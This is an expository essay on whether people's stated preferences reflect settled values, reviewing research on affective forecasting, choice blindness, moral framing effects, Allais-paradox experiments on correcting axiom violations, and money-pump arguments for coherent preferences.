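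The students were much worse at predicting their grades than their feelings about them. About 60% expected a grade in the A range, but only 18% got one. Full information would also have to correct mistakes like this, which may well matter more to people's decisions than slightly pessimistic forecasts of their mood.

Levine and colleagues then combined 84 forecasting studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated their future feelings by 0.55 standard deviations, but the size of the error depended on how and when researchers asked about the actual feelings. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had both worked on the original experiments, objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, used a faulty classification, miscoded some studies, and averaged conditions designed to have opposite effects.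 The last column gives their corrections to the two most disputed figures.

| Question about actual feelings | Average overestimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | |
| In general, straight after the event | 0.16 | |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, straight afterwards | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without disputed studies |

Each of the two disputed figures rests on only seven studies, so recoding a few can change the result from no error to a moderate one. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) reply that their opponents recoded studies selectively, rather than stating a rule and applying it to every study.

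Part of the dispute is about what counts as a delay in asking people how they feel. In one of Gilbert's experiments, people read an article about a child's death, answered a couple of questions about how well written it was, and then said how they felt. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call this a delayed question. Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment. People who had seen only a summary predicted how bad the article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers averaged 4.33 immediately after finishing, 3.41 after the questions about the writing, and 2.93 after watching a neutral video for two minutes. The gap of 0.59 between the predictions and the immediate ratings was not statistically significant, which doesn't show that there was no difference. The difference of 1.40 between the immediate ratings and those made after the video is more striking.

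The two sides agree that people exaggerate how much a single event will change their general happiness. They disagree about whether people can foresee how they will feel while thinking about the event, though the evidence suggests that people are at least better at this. This is a problem for accounts that require vivid imagination. Someone could perfectly imagine being denied tenure and still overestimate the damage, because imagining it means attending to it, and people who have been denied tenure spend most of their time attending to other things. An ideal self would need to know how often each fact would come to mind, as well as what it would feel like when it did.

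### Everyday forecasts

People may predict their feelings more accurately for ordinary days than for rare events such as elections and tenure decisions. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) followed 209 people in Australia for a week. Each evening participants predicted how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100, and during the day they rated their feelings up to nine times on their phones. They overestimated the next day's positive feelings by about 3 points and negative feelings by about 6. Their predictions for the whole week were worse, at least for negative feelings, which they overestimated by 16 points.

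Each evening, participants also recalled how they had felt that day, and their forecasts of negative feelings matched these recollections almost exactly. But they remembered their days as nearly 6 points worse than they had reported at the time. If people's memories are wrong in the same direction as their predictions, they won't easily learn from experience to predict better.

Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate at forecasting their feelings. The average errors are small, but people were much worse at predicting which days would be better than others. When people expected a day to be 10 points more positive than usual for them, their ratings during the day were on average only 2.6 points more positive. Forecasts of particular events were somewhat better. Each morning for two weeks, 69 people in a second study named the thing they were least looking forward to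 and predicted how it would make them feel. When they expected an event to produce negative feelings one point stronger than usual on a five-point scale, it produced feelings about half a point stronger.

Other research is similarly mixed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites studies in which people overestimate their future feelings, underestimate them or predict them accurately. It also notes that two-thirds of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, so the literature may make people seem worse at forecasting than they are. Overall, most people seem to know roughly what they will enjoy and dislike, but exaggerate how much a single bad event will affect their lives.

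### What happens when people are informed and discuss

People's political opinions also depend on facts they may not know. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups with moderators, question experts, and then answer the survey again. In September 2019, the political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond organised a deliberative poll in Texas called America in One Room. More than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. A control group answered the same questions before and after the event but didn't attend.

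Fishkin and colleagues reported the results in 2021 in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and the control group showed no comparable change. For example, the share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%.

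The control group makes it unlikely that news events or answering the survey twice caused the changes. But it can't show which part of the weekend did, because participants received information, spent time thinking about it, and met people they would not normally talk to. Brandt would have worried about the meetings, since his procedure excludes social influence. A participant who softens his views after meeting an immigrant may have learned something about immigrants' lives, or he may have been embarrassed to repeat his old opinion in person. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need another group that read the same materials at home and never met.

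The participants may also have had settled values even if their opinions changed a lot. Most views about policy depend on beliefs about what the policy would do, as in Tubert's example of the bus to the beach. A voter who wants orderly borders and decent treatment for families may change his mind about deportation after learning more about how the immigration system works, without changing either aim. The poll is therefore good evidence that many voters would want different policies if they knew more and talked to each other, but much weaker evidence about whether their aims would change.

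### Defending a choice one didn't make

Reflecting on a choice seems to require at least knowing what one chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. Three times in the session, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph. Participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps at the time. In most of the other cases, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Researchers call this choice blindness.

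Researchers who study choice blindness usually infer that people have little insight into their own reasons. If so, an account of value that relies on reflection has a problem, because people could examine their motives carefully and still identify false ones. But this inference depends on the assumption that participants who didn't report a swap hadn't noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, with 64 people in two computerised experiments without sleight of hand.

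In the first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs in 30 rounds, and in eight of these the computer then showed them the wrong picture. They mentioned 56% of the swaps when explaining their choices. The researchers later revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Participants identified five-sixths of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the pairs that had not been swapped. Of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choosing them anyway, so they were cooperating with the experiment rather than being deceived about their own minds.

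The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more after a swap than after a correct picture, even when the participant did not mention the swap.

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in the original research, and its results are less clear. The 23 participants mentioned 60% of the swaps. Afterwards, they identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked 9% of the other pairs. Their pupils widened even after swaps that they neither mentioned nor remembered. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, or their pupils may have responded to something they weren't aware of. So the evidence that people notice swaps without saying so is weakest for the kind of picture that made choice blindness famous. Grassi and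 colleagues accept that their results may not fully carry over to experiments with sleight of hand. Someone who has just been handed a photograph by a researcher has more reason to doubt their own memory than someone who suspects a computer error.

Few people have settled values about which of two strangers is prettier. Participants were less likely to mention that the pictures had been swapped when they had been unsure of their choice, and one called his a "50:50 decision". Someone that unsure loses little by accepting the other picture.

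People can fail to notice when their stated moral opinions have been reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper questionnaire on a clipboard. Participants rated their agreement with moral principles and with statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. When they turned the page, a slip carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. They found that 69% of participants failed to detect at least one of the two reversals, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what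 they had said a few minutes before.

Some people may also have noticed the change and said nothing, but it seems unlikely that they would argue at length for a moral view they knew they rejected just to avoid correcting an experimenter. It is more plausible that many had no firm opinion on that question. Grassi and colleagues cite studies in which people were more likely to notice changes to their answers when they had strong attitudes on the subject, and noticed almost all changes to answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

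This result suggests that some people lack settled values on some questions, not just facts. But participants had to answer quickly, so the experiment can't show what they would have concluded after thinking the question over. It does show that being able to give good reasons for an opinion is poor evidence of having reflected on it. A person's fluent explanation of what they want now is therefore not a reliable guide to what their ideal self would want.

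### The order of moral cases

Professional philosophers have reflected on moral questions more than almost anyone, so their judgements should be less sensitive to irrelevant details. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by varying the order in which they presented hypothetical cases to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities.

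One pair of cases involved a runaway railway vehicle that will kill five people. In the first case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. But those who consider pushing first tend to judge diverting more harshly than those who consider diverting first, and so to see less difference between the two. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used cases about harming by action or omission, and about whether bad luck makes an act worse. The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

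In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would make philosophers' judgments depend less on the order in which they saw the cases. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. This did not reduce the effect of order. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected, and neither were those who said they were experts on the issue.

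The 2015 study also tested for framing effects, in which people judge the same options differently depending on how they are described. It used a version of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 problem, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 72% of students preferred the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and only 22% preferred it. Since the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would presumably have answered differently if given the other description. In the 2015 study, philosophers showed a substantial framing effect too, and again the delay did not help.

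Missing information can't easily explain these results, because the descriptions give everyone the same facts. (Some people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two versions of the disease problem different, but the railway cases have no such ambiguity.) The results are therefore evidence about reflection, and they suggest that at least some people have no settled view about some of the cases, but not that everyone lacks one. If 60% of people approve of diverting the vehicle when the cases come in one order and 40% approve when they come in the other, as many as 80% might give the same answer in either order.

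A short enforced pause is also not a fair test of the repeated, well-timed reflection that Brandt had in mind. A philosopher who saw both descriptions of the disease problem side by side might well revise one answer, as some people do with inconsistent choices between gambles. The philosophers' years of training are a better test of long reflection. That training had no visible effect, though it was rarely aimed at this particular weakness.

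Some of the effect of order may come from trying to be consistent. Suppose someone feels sure that pushing is wrong, is inclined to allow diverting, and thinks that similar cases deserve similar answers. If she considers pushing first, she condemns it, and then condemns diverting because it looks similar. If she considers diverting first, she allows it, but she still condemns pushing because she is so sure it is wrong. Her view of diverting therefore depends on which case she considers first. This is a small example of the general claim that different routes of reflection can leave the same person with different values. More time to think would help her only if it gave her a reason to trust one of her two reactions to diverting over the other.

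## Do people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes?

A researcher who finds a conflict among someone's choices can point it out and ask whether they want to change any of them. People who change a choice presumably think they made a mistake, and people who keep them all may have meant what they chose. Economists and psychologists have run such tests since the 1960s. Many test independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which of the two a person prefers. These tests go back to a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952.

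### The Allais choices

Allais asked people to make two choices. The prizes are in millions of francs.

First choice:

- **A:** 100 for certain.
- **B:** a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100, and a 1% chance of nothing.

Second choice:

- **C:** an 11% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing.
- **D:** a 10% chance of 500, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. A would make them rich for certain, so even a 1% risk of ending up with nothing seems foolish. In the second choice they will probably win nothing either way, so they may as well give up one percentage point of their chance of winning for a prize five times as large.

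To see why this breaks independence, take a further gamble, L, which pays 500 with a chance of 10 in 11 and otherwise nothing. An 11% chance of playing L amounts to a 10% chance of 500 and a 1% chance of nothing. The four options can then be rewritten:

- A is an 11% chance of 100 and an 89% chance of 100.
- B is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of 100.
- C is an 11% chance of 100 and an 89% chance of nothing.
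- D is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing.

A and B share their second part, so by independence anyone who prefers A to B must prefer 100 to L. C and D also share their second part, so anyone who prefers D to C must prefer L to 100. Nobody can prefer 100 to L and also L to 100, so anyone who prefers both A to B and D to C violates independence.

Utilities give the same result. Preferring A to B means that u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0), which simplifies to

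0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0), which simplifies to the same inequality reversed. No utility function satisfies both, however cautious the person is.

The rewriting assumes that people treat an 11% chance of playing L as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. Mongin points out in *The Allais paradox* that someone could choose A and D by rejecting that assumption while keeping independence. Mongin also argues that Allais meant the problem as an argument about how a rational person may choose, and that economists only later came to treat it mainly as evidence of how people do choose.

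Allais collected 101 replies to a questionnaire in 1952, and 46% of them conflicted with expected utility. In the first proper experiments the figure was mostly between 27% and 42%. Most people whose answers conflict with the theory take the safer option in the first of Allais's two choices (A) and the riskier option in the second (D), rather than the reverse (B and C). Random error could produce this lopsided pattern if people found one of the two choices harder. But in experiments on Allais-type choices, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues found a systematic preference that random error could not explain.

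### Savage's correction

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, was at the time building a theory of rational choice on axioms that included the sure-thing principle, which also rules out choosing both A and D. When Allais put the problem to him, Savage made exactly those choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he explained how he had changed his mind. He imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would settle each gamble. With Allais's prizes, the gambles look like this:

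| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference whether Savage chose A or B, or whether he chose C or D. So only the first 11 tickets should matter, and on those the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Savage decided he would rather have the sure prize on those tickets, so he kept A and switched from D to C. In doing so, he wrote, "I have corrected an error".

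The table shows that one of Savage's choices had to change, but he could equally have kept D and switched from A to B. A defender of Allais can also object to the table itself, because the attraction of A is that it pays out whichever ticket comes up, and comparing the gambles one column at a time hides this. The presentation of the gambles does affect what people choose. *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes an experiment in which the usual pattern disappeared when the researchers split the outcomes into separate parts, much as the tickets do. The split display may help people see their error, or it may distract them from something they care about.

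### Arguments for both sides

Savage was defending his own theory, so his change of mind is weak evidence about anyone else. Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) tested business people on several axioms. After they had chosen, he gave them two written answers that supposedly came from other participants, one defending independence and one defending the Allais choices. He then interviewed them about their reasons, and by the end they had moved towards independence. But being asked to explain a choice again may seem like a hint that it was wrong.

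Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) had 29 participants make hypothetical choices, read an argument for choosing differently, and then choose again instead of being interviewed. At the end, 17 still made the Allais choices. In a second experiment, different people rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument above Savage's, but then mostly chose as Savage would have recommended.

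Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real money. Those who had broken the axiom read Savage's argument, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's.

| First pair of choices | People | Argument they read | Switched to the choices it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the axiom | 60 | Savage's | 32 (53%) |
| Obeyed the axiom | 87 | Allais's | 31 (36%) |

Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers, but more people read Allais's, so the number of people who broke the axiom barely changed, from 60 in the first round to 61 in the second. In the first round, violations were about equally common in both directions, but in the second, 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern.

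Humphrey and Kruse had no group that chose again without reading anything, so some of the switching may have been random. It can't all have been random, because 31 of the people who had obeyed the axiom switched to Allais's pattern and only two switched to the opposite one. Many people can evidently be persuaded to accept the axiom or to reject it, so it is hard to say that either answer was their real view.

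### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid arguing with anyone. They asked people which rules they wanted to follow before any conflict came up, so that each person could later be confronted with their own opinion instead of an expert's. The 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University. The experiment covered transitivity, independence, dominance and three further axioms:

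- **Irrelevant alternatives.** Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when C is not available.
- **Branch independence.** If two gambles offer the same chance of the same outcome, replacing that shared outcome in both leaves the preference unchanged. (The Allais choices break this axiom too.)
- **Consistency.** Someone who picks A over B will do so every time.

In the first stage, participants decided whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. Coloured circles stood for gambles they had not yet seen. A participant who accepted transitivity, and later preferred blue to orange and orange to green, would automatically get blue over green if that decision counted for payment. A participant who declined would choose between blue and green personally. The rules included the axioms, their opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", and some meaningless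 rules. The opposites were included to identify people who would accept any rule a researcher showed them.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles, many taken from earlier experiments in which people had often broken the axioms. In the third, they saw each rule they had accepted beside any choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

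On average, about 85% of participants accepted each axiom and about 10% accepted its opposite. People who accepted an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who declined it, a difference that could be chance. When people had broken an axiom they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they did both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistaken choices and the 13% as mistakes about which axioms to accept.

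Some of the unresolved conflicts probably reflect tiredness. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to decline a rule and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A person can also accept a rule in general and still want an exception to it. But these participants had agreed to let the rule choose for them in every case, so if they wanted exceptions, they had agreed to too much.

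### Simple axioms and complicated ones

The overall figure is 47%, but the figures for individual axioms differ widely. The table shows how often participants resolved a conflict in each way. The last column shows how often participants who had accepted the opposite of an axiom changed their choices to fit that opposite.

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped axiom | Left conflict | Changed choices to fit the opposite |
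|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% |

Dominance was the most popular axiom, accepted by 90% of participants, but people were least likely to correct their violations of it. It accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts because the experiment included several choices that tempted people to violate it. If each axiom were weighted equally, the share of conflicts in which people changed their choices would be about 57%.

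In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time to test whether people were more likely to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite. If not, the changes may show only that some people like to follow whatever rule they are given. People clearly favoured the axiom only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The original researchers had already found no such preference for the independence axiom in an online experiment with 500 people, who changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the axiom and 31% of conflicts with its opposite.

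Many economists have relied on the overall result. Bayle and colleagues examined 86 papers that cite the experiment and found that 55 use it to support the idea that people who break axioms are making mistakes and are willing to correct them.

For some axioms, though, the comparison had little chance of finding a difference. People corrected a larger share of their violations of consistency than of any other axiom, but so few had accepted the opposite of consistency that the last column is based on only seven conflicts. The reanalysis therefore does not show whether people see those violations as mistakes.

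Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. On average, people who had accepted and broken the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases, while those who had accepted and broken its opposite changed theirs to fit the opposite in 7%. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than in Ohio, where the comparable figures were 71% and 17%. The online participants also seem to have understood less of what they were agreeing to. Since 78% accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its opposite, at least 29% must have accepted both.

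One explanation is that people correct violations they can understand. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of gambles, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to see how such a rule applies to their choices even when it is explained on screen. Consistency doesn't fit this explanation, since it is the simplest of the six rules, although the small numbers may be the reason. The same researchers also describe violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom, in line with Slovic and Tversky's results. That conflicts with their first interpretation, because people who can't see that a choice breaks a rule haven't rejected the rule.

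Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, split independence into six simpler axioms to make it easier to understand. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investment choices, where the outcomes were amounts they could spend each year in retirement. The same choice appeared in different forms, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same odds. The researchers then showed students both of their answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing in both cases. Students whose answers didn't match their opinion could change one answer, change both, or leave them alone.

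Two to four weeks later, 237 of these students repeated the procedure. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies between different forms of the same choice fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and their circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. So people seem willing to correct most violations of independence when researchers present independence in small enough steps.

But the question may have nudged them towards consistency. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed. Students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they were not changing their answers simply because someone had asked. But students who thought the researchers wanted matching answers would also revise the inconsistent pairs and leave the consistent ones alone. The retirement savings were imaginary too, so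 students lost no money by trying to please the researchers.

Students did not correct their violations of one axiom, which states that what might have happened instead should not affect a choice. This counts against the idea that they were just trying to please, since they could have matched their answers here as well. The result also resembles the disagreement between Allais and Savage. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing when 99 of the 100 tickets would have paid out, while someone who picks D and draws the same ticket also gets nothing, but probably would have anyway. Savage's reasoning treats these two outcomes as equal, but many people apparently don't feel that they are.

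Benjamin and colleagues connect their method with idealised-agent accounts, citing Railton and Smith. They argue that reconsidered choices are closer than first choices to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. This is plausible where students had failed to notice that two descriptions matched, but it is less clear that two sessions in a laboratory bring anyone much closer to Railton's all-knowing A+.

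### Intentional violations

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the Ohio design and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their experiment at the University of Bonn tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires people to treat two gambles with the same odds alike. They left out the opposite rules and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. In the final stage, every participant saw all their choices relating to an axiom together, including those that obeyed it, and could revise any of them.

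Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the person ended up not accepting the axiom and still violating it. Among the 237 participants in the main experiment, about 70% of the violations that clearly fit one of these categories were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

Much of the difference from the Ohio results comes from whom the researchers counted. Suppose someone declines to accept transitivity as a rule in the first stage, breaks it in the second, and changes nothing in the third. Nielsen and Rehbeck would leave this person out when counting mistakes, because the person's choices didn't conflict with a rule they had accepted. Herweg and colleagues would record an intentional violation. When they counted only people who had accepted the axiom at the start, the share of violations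 recorded as intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

| Axiom | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, those who first accepted the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Both ways of counting are biased. Leaving out everyone who declined an axiom removes the people most likely to break it on purpose. Including them can count people as intentional violators when they only declined to let a rule choose for them. As Nielsen and Rehbeck note, someone may agree with transitivity and expect to follow it without help. A person who declined for that reason, broke the axiom, and was then too tired or bored to revise anything would still be counted as an intentional violator. In only 29% of the intentional cases had the person first accepted the axiom and then dropped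 it. Those cases are the best evidence of intention, because the person had to act to end up in that category.

A gap remains even among people who had accepted the axiom, so the counting rule doesn't fully explain it. For transitivity, 43% of the clear cases in Bonn were intentional, while people in Ohio who resolved the conflict dropped transitivity only about 7% of the time.

Herweg and colleagues had expected regret to be part of the explanation. A list of prizes and odds gives people no way of knowing what they would have won with the other gamble, so they have little reason to worry about regretting their choice. In Bonn, most participants saw which prizes went together, as in this example:

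| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first gamble dominates the second, since both offer a 20% chance of €30 but the chance of winning at least €9 is 62% with the first and 58% with the second. Still, someone who picks the first gamble may win nothing and know that the second would have paid €30. The largest possible regret from picking the second gamble is smaller, because a person who misses €30 from the first still gets €9. A person who especially dreads large regrets could choose the second gamble for that reason.

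To test this, the researchers gave 112 other people the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and odds. Nobody broke dominance, whereas 52% had done so at least once in the main experiment. But the intentional share for the other three axioms hardly changed, ranging from 71% to 87%. So the display affected how often people broke some axioms, but it doesn't seem to explain why they stood by their violations.

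The opposite rules may also have raised acceptance of the axioms, since an axiom may look more sensible next to its absurd opposite. Benjamin and colleagues had already criticised the Ohio experiment for showing people nothing that might count against the axioms, such as the prospect of regret. Without the opposites, 68% of people in Bonn accepted transitivity, compared with 83% in Ohio, and 40% accepted branch independence, compared with 82%. But Herweg and colleagues also explained the rules differently, so nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to the missing opposites. Leaving them out also makes it impossible to spot people who would accept any rule.

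The two experiments also differed in how they presented the conflicts. In Ohio, people dealt with each violation separately, which may have made it look like a slip. In Bonn, someone who had broken an axiom twice saw both cases side by side and could more easily conclude that they disagreed with the axiom. Neither experiment varied the presentation on its own.

The Bonn researchers tried to sort people as well as violations. About 11% of the 237 participants never broke an axiom, another 11% did so only by mistake, and 23% did so only intentionally. The remaining 55% fit none of these groups. Some of them corrected one violation and stood by another, and others ended the experiment still accepting an axiom that their final choices broke.

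## Is incoherence a defect?

Keeping circular preferences after seeing the circle is a mistake only if something is wrong with incoherence. The harm of ignorance is easy to see, since the man who drinks the petrol gets something he doesn't want. The job-seeker who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A knows all the facts, so it is less obvious why an ideal self should have to give up one of those preferences. The best-known answer is that a trader could use the circle to take the job-seeker's money.

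### The money pump

Suppose the person holds job A, and a trader who controls all three jobs charges 100 for each swap. The person pays to swap A for C because C pays 4,000 more, then pays to swap C for B because B has a shorter commute. They then pay to swap B for A because A's commute is shorter still. They are back in their original job with 300 less, and the cycle can repeat. If they count each fee as a cut in pay, they would accept any fee below 1,000 a swap under their own rule, so a single round could cost them almost 3,000.

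Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses stories like this to argue that circular preferences are irrational. His main premises are:

- Someone who prefers one option to another would pay at least a tiny amount to get it.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- What it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open, not on those one has already passed up.
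- People foresee their own later choices and take them into account, at least while they have chosen rationally so far.
- If some set of preferences would force a person to choose irrationally in any possible situation, it is irrational to have those preferences at all.

The person must also know about every offer in advance, because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do.

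The last premise is a response to the objection that nobody meets traders like this. Gustafsson thinks that whether people are rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. He does not claim that circular preferences are likely to cost anyone money. Another objection is that the person could refuse to pay for swaps. The premise about paying a tiny amount is a response to this, since someone who wouldn't give up a penny to have C instead of A hardly prefers C.

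Foresight is a better defence. A person who knows that all three offers are coming can work backwards. Once they held B, they would pay to swap it for A, so trading C for B would leave them with A, having paid 300 in total. They would rather keep C, so they pay 100 for it and stop, with a job they prefer to the one they had.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz overcame this defence with a persistent trader. But his pump works only if people keep trusting themselves to choose rationally even after they have chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) that this problem doesn't arise if each rational choice ends the dealings at once. Gustafsson's book describes such a pump, in which the trader makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the person accepts one.

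| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A, pays 100 | Goes on to offer 2 and ends up with B | Accepts |
| 2 | Swaps A for B, free | Goes on to offer 3 and ends up with C | Accepts |
| 3 | Swaps A for C, free | Keeps A, free | Accepts |

The reasoning starts in the bottom row. The person would take C at the third offer, so the second offer amounts to a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A with 100 less, and they prefer A to B by more than 100. So they pay at once to keep a job they could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

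### Sticking to a plan

The person could decide at the start to refuse everything, and then do so. But at the third offer they can have C for free, and they prefer it to A. Gustafsson examines several ways a plan might stop them from taking C. They could choose against their own preference, but if that preference already reflects everything they care about, this looks irrational. The plan could change their preference so that they favour A over C, but then their preferences are no longer circular, which is what the argument recommends. It could make them unable to accept C, but making a plan doesn't normally remove anyone's ability to break it.

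They might also care about keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational too, because the reasons for making the plan no longer apply at the third offer. They planned to refuse every offer to avoid paying 100, and the trader has stopped asking for that.

This is the most disputable step in the argument. The person who can stick to a plan keeps A and the 100, while the person who follows their preferences at each step loses the 100, though both have the same preferences among jobs. A defender of planning can say that this is a good reason to be someone who can stick to a plan, and that the reason still holds at the third offer. Gustafsson has to reply that only the remaining options count.

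The same premise is even more contentious when it is used to argue for independence. Suppose someone makes Allais's choice of D, a 10% chance of 500 million francs, over C, an 11% chance of 100 million, but would prefer a certain 100 million to L, a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million. They hold D in the form of an 11% chance of playing L. A trader offers to go away for a small fee. If they refuse and then win the chance to play L, the trader will offer to replace L with a certain 100 million. They know they would accept, which would turn D into C. They prefer D, so they pay the fee, although they could have kept D for free by refusing both offers.

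Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump that needs only the Allais choices. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) extends the method to people who avoid gambles with unknown odds. But someone who defends the Allais choices may think that what might have happened matters, and so reject the premise that only the remaining options count. The students in the retirement savings experiment declined to correct their violations of an axiom much like this premise. So the pump is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects independence for that reason, though it has more force against circular preferences.

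Even if a money pump would succeed, the possible loss doesn't seem to be what makes the preferences irrational, because only a trader with full knowledge of the person's mind could inflict it, and that will almost certainly never happen. Several philosophers, including David Lewis, have therefore argued that being open to such traders is a sign of irrationality, not its cause. They still need to explain what the underlying fault is.

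### Coherence for its own sake

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip distinguish two kinds of rationality. Substantive rationality means responding correctly to reasons. A man who bets his life savings on a horse probably fails at this, however well the bet fits his other attitudes. Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together. A woman is structurally irrational if she intends to go to medical school, believes she must take the entrance exam to do so, and doesn't intend to take it. We can tell this without knowing whether medical school is a good idea for her.

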